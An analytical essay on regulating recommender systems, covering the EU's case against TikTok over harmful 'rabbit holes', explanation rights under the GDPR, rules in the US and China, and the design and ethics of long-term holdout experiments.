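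The Commission's case against TikTok concerns risk assessment and mitigation, under Articles 34 and 35, more than explanation. TikTok could explain its recommender well and still break these articles, or reduce the harm without explaining the recommender any better. The Commission didn't need a complete explanation to reach its findings. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators used internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. An official said that they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

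The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests. That is reasonable, but until it publishes more, outsiders can't check its conclusions any better than they can check TikTok's denial.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) analyses TikTok's 2025 risk report. In the report, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" could harm well-being even when each video follows its rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Readers cannot tell from these ratings how much of the risk came from the recommender.

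The evidence for the lower rating was also weak. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that spread out similar videos that are permitted but could be harmful in large numbers. But the report cited removals of videos that broke the rules as evidence. Isola points out that these removals don't show whether a person still receives a fifth permitted video on the same theme. The report also didn't state how much repetition TikTok allows.

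A better report would state a limit and measure the results against it. For example, TikTok could report what share of people who watched one video about extreme dieting to the end were shown more than ten similar videos in their next hundred. If the safeguard cut that share from 8 to 2 per cent, readers could see both the improvement and how many people still exceeded the limit. Researchers could check the figure using automated accounts.

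The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time to recommend videos. If someone watches 200 videos, likes four and rejects one, the system can now use 200 viewing times as well as the five explicit reactions. Without viewing time, it would have only the five reactions. Its recommendations might become less accurate, particularly for people who never tap anything, but they would be much easier to explain, because people are more likely to remember that they liked a cooking video than that they lingered on one for eleven seconds.

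A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would apply a weaker version of this to every platform. According to Martin, it would prohibit platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. If courts read "solely" literally, a platform could comply by adding survey answers to its scoring formula with a weight close to zero. To prevent this, the rule would need a test of how much the other signals change the feed.

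### When a recommendation is a decision

Privacy law gives individuals a right to a kind of explanation that the DSA does not require, but only for certain decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and people subject to them can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

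The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be acceptable to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the privacy regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

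The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made, so a plausible story about the applicant is not enough. The suggested approach is a counterfactual, which would show an applicant which data counted against them, but not necessarily why the company chose to count those data. Platforms could produce a counterfactual for a feed by rerunning a request with some of the person's past actions removed.

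Most recommendations probably fall outside the rule, because seeing one football post rather than another has no significant effect on anyone. But the EDPB concludes in its guidelines that showing specific content through a recommender system could count as a decision, particularly where it can have serious consequences for the person. A system that hid job offers from someone, or sent dieting videos to someone with an eating disorder, would be more likely to fall under the rule.

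Rabbit holes don't fit the idea of a decision well. The harm may come from 500 videos, none serious on its own, that the system chose across many separate requests. A court might treat the whole pattern as one decision, or it might find that no decision had a significant effect. The guidelines leave the first possibility open, but they do not bind the courts.

### Rules outside the DSA

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest "gatekeeper" companies, restricts one objective, favouring a company's own products, without asking companies to explain it. Franck and Peitz describe how the Act limits the design of recommender systems, although it doesn't regulate their power to steer people as such. Under Article 6(5), for example, a gatekeeper must not rank its own products more favourably than similar ones from other businesses. A regulator can compare how the company treats the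 two groups without proving what its managers intended. This works because the prohibited result is fairly clear. It would be harder to define one for a feed that makes people angry.

Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required providers to publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their systems. Users must be able to switch off personal recommendations and to select or delete the labels used to target them. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities. But the rules also require providers to promote "mainstream" values, so the state sets some of the objectives. A company has little reason to publish a purpose that conflicts with those objectives, and independent researchers have few means of checking what it publishes.

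In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, but these laws don't require platforms to explain much. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection does not cover a platform's own design decisions, so evidence that a harm came from the ranking weights, for example, could matter in court. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the protection covers recommendations.

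Minnesota's 2024 law on social media manipulation, as passed, requires platforms to publish information about their product experiments on 1,000 or more users. This includes how the changes affected users' exposure to content they considered good or bad.

### Publishing measures and experiments

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, made a broader proposal in its report *Better Feeds* (2025). Platforms would disclose the main inputs and weights of their recommender systems and the measures they use to judge the teams that build those systems. They would also run long-term holdout experiments, which exempt a random group of users from changes to the system for many months, and publish the results after an independent audit.

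The second disclosure would reveal *J*, the measure a company uses to choose its weights. The holdouts would reveal the combined effect of many small changes. Ordinary tests lasting a few weeks may miss a 0.1 per cent loss in satisfaction, but a combined loss of 1 per cent after a year is much easier to detect.

These experiments need only a small share of users. If 61 per cent of users return each week, a platform with 45 million users would need a holdout group of about 210,000, less than half a per cent, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points in that rate. But like other experiments on individuals, a holdout would miss effects that reach everybody, including the holdout group. A company could also choose flattering measures, and an audit of the arithmetic would not catch that. If X reported how often people came back but not how they felt afterwards,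 the results could be accurate and still hide a harm.

Withholding protective changes from a control group also raises an ethical problem, as a case reported by Martin shows. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained, he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The review can't show whether those changes would have saved him.

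This problem is worse for rare harms, which require larger groups to detect than common outcomes do. The platform would need a control group of about two million to detect with the same reliability that a harm had risen from 1 to 1.2 cases per 10,000 people. A company therefore has a statistical reason to withhold a safety measure from more people in the cases where withholding it could do the most damage. A law that required holdouts could limit them to changes meant to increase activity or revenue, and require platforms to give safety measures to everyone once there was good evidence that they worked.
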